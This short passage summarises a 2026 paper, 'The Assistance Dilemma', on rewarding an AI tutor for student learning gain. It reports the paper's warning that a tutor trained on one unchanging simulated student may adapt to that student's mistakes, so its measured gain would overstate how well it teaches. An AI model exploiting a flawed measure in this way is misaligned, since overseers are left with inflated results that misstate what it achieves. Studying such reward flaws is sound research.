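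*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards a tutor for learning gain and finds that this alone isn't enough, because whether the reward favours teaching over telling depends on how the system measures learning. The tutor trained with a single simulated student whose model never changed. The paper warns that the tutor may adapt to that student's mistakes, in which case the measured gain would overstate how well it teaches anyone else.
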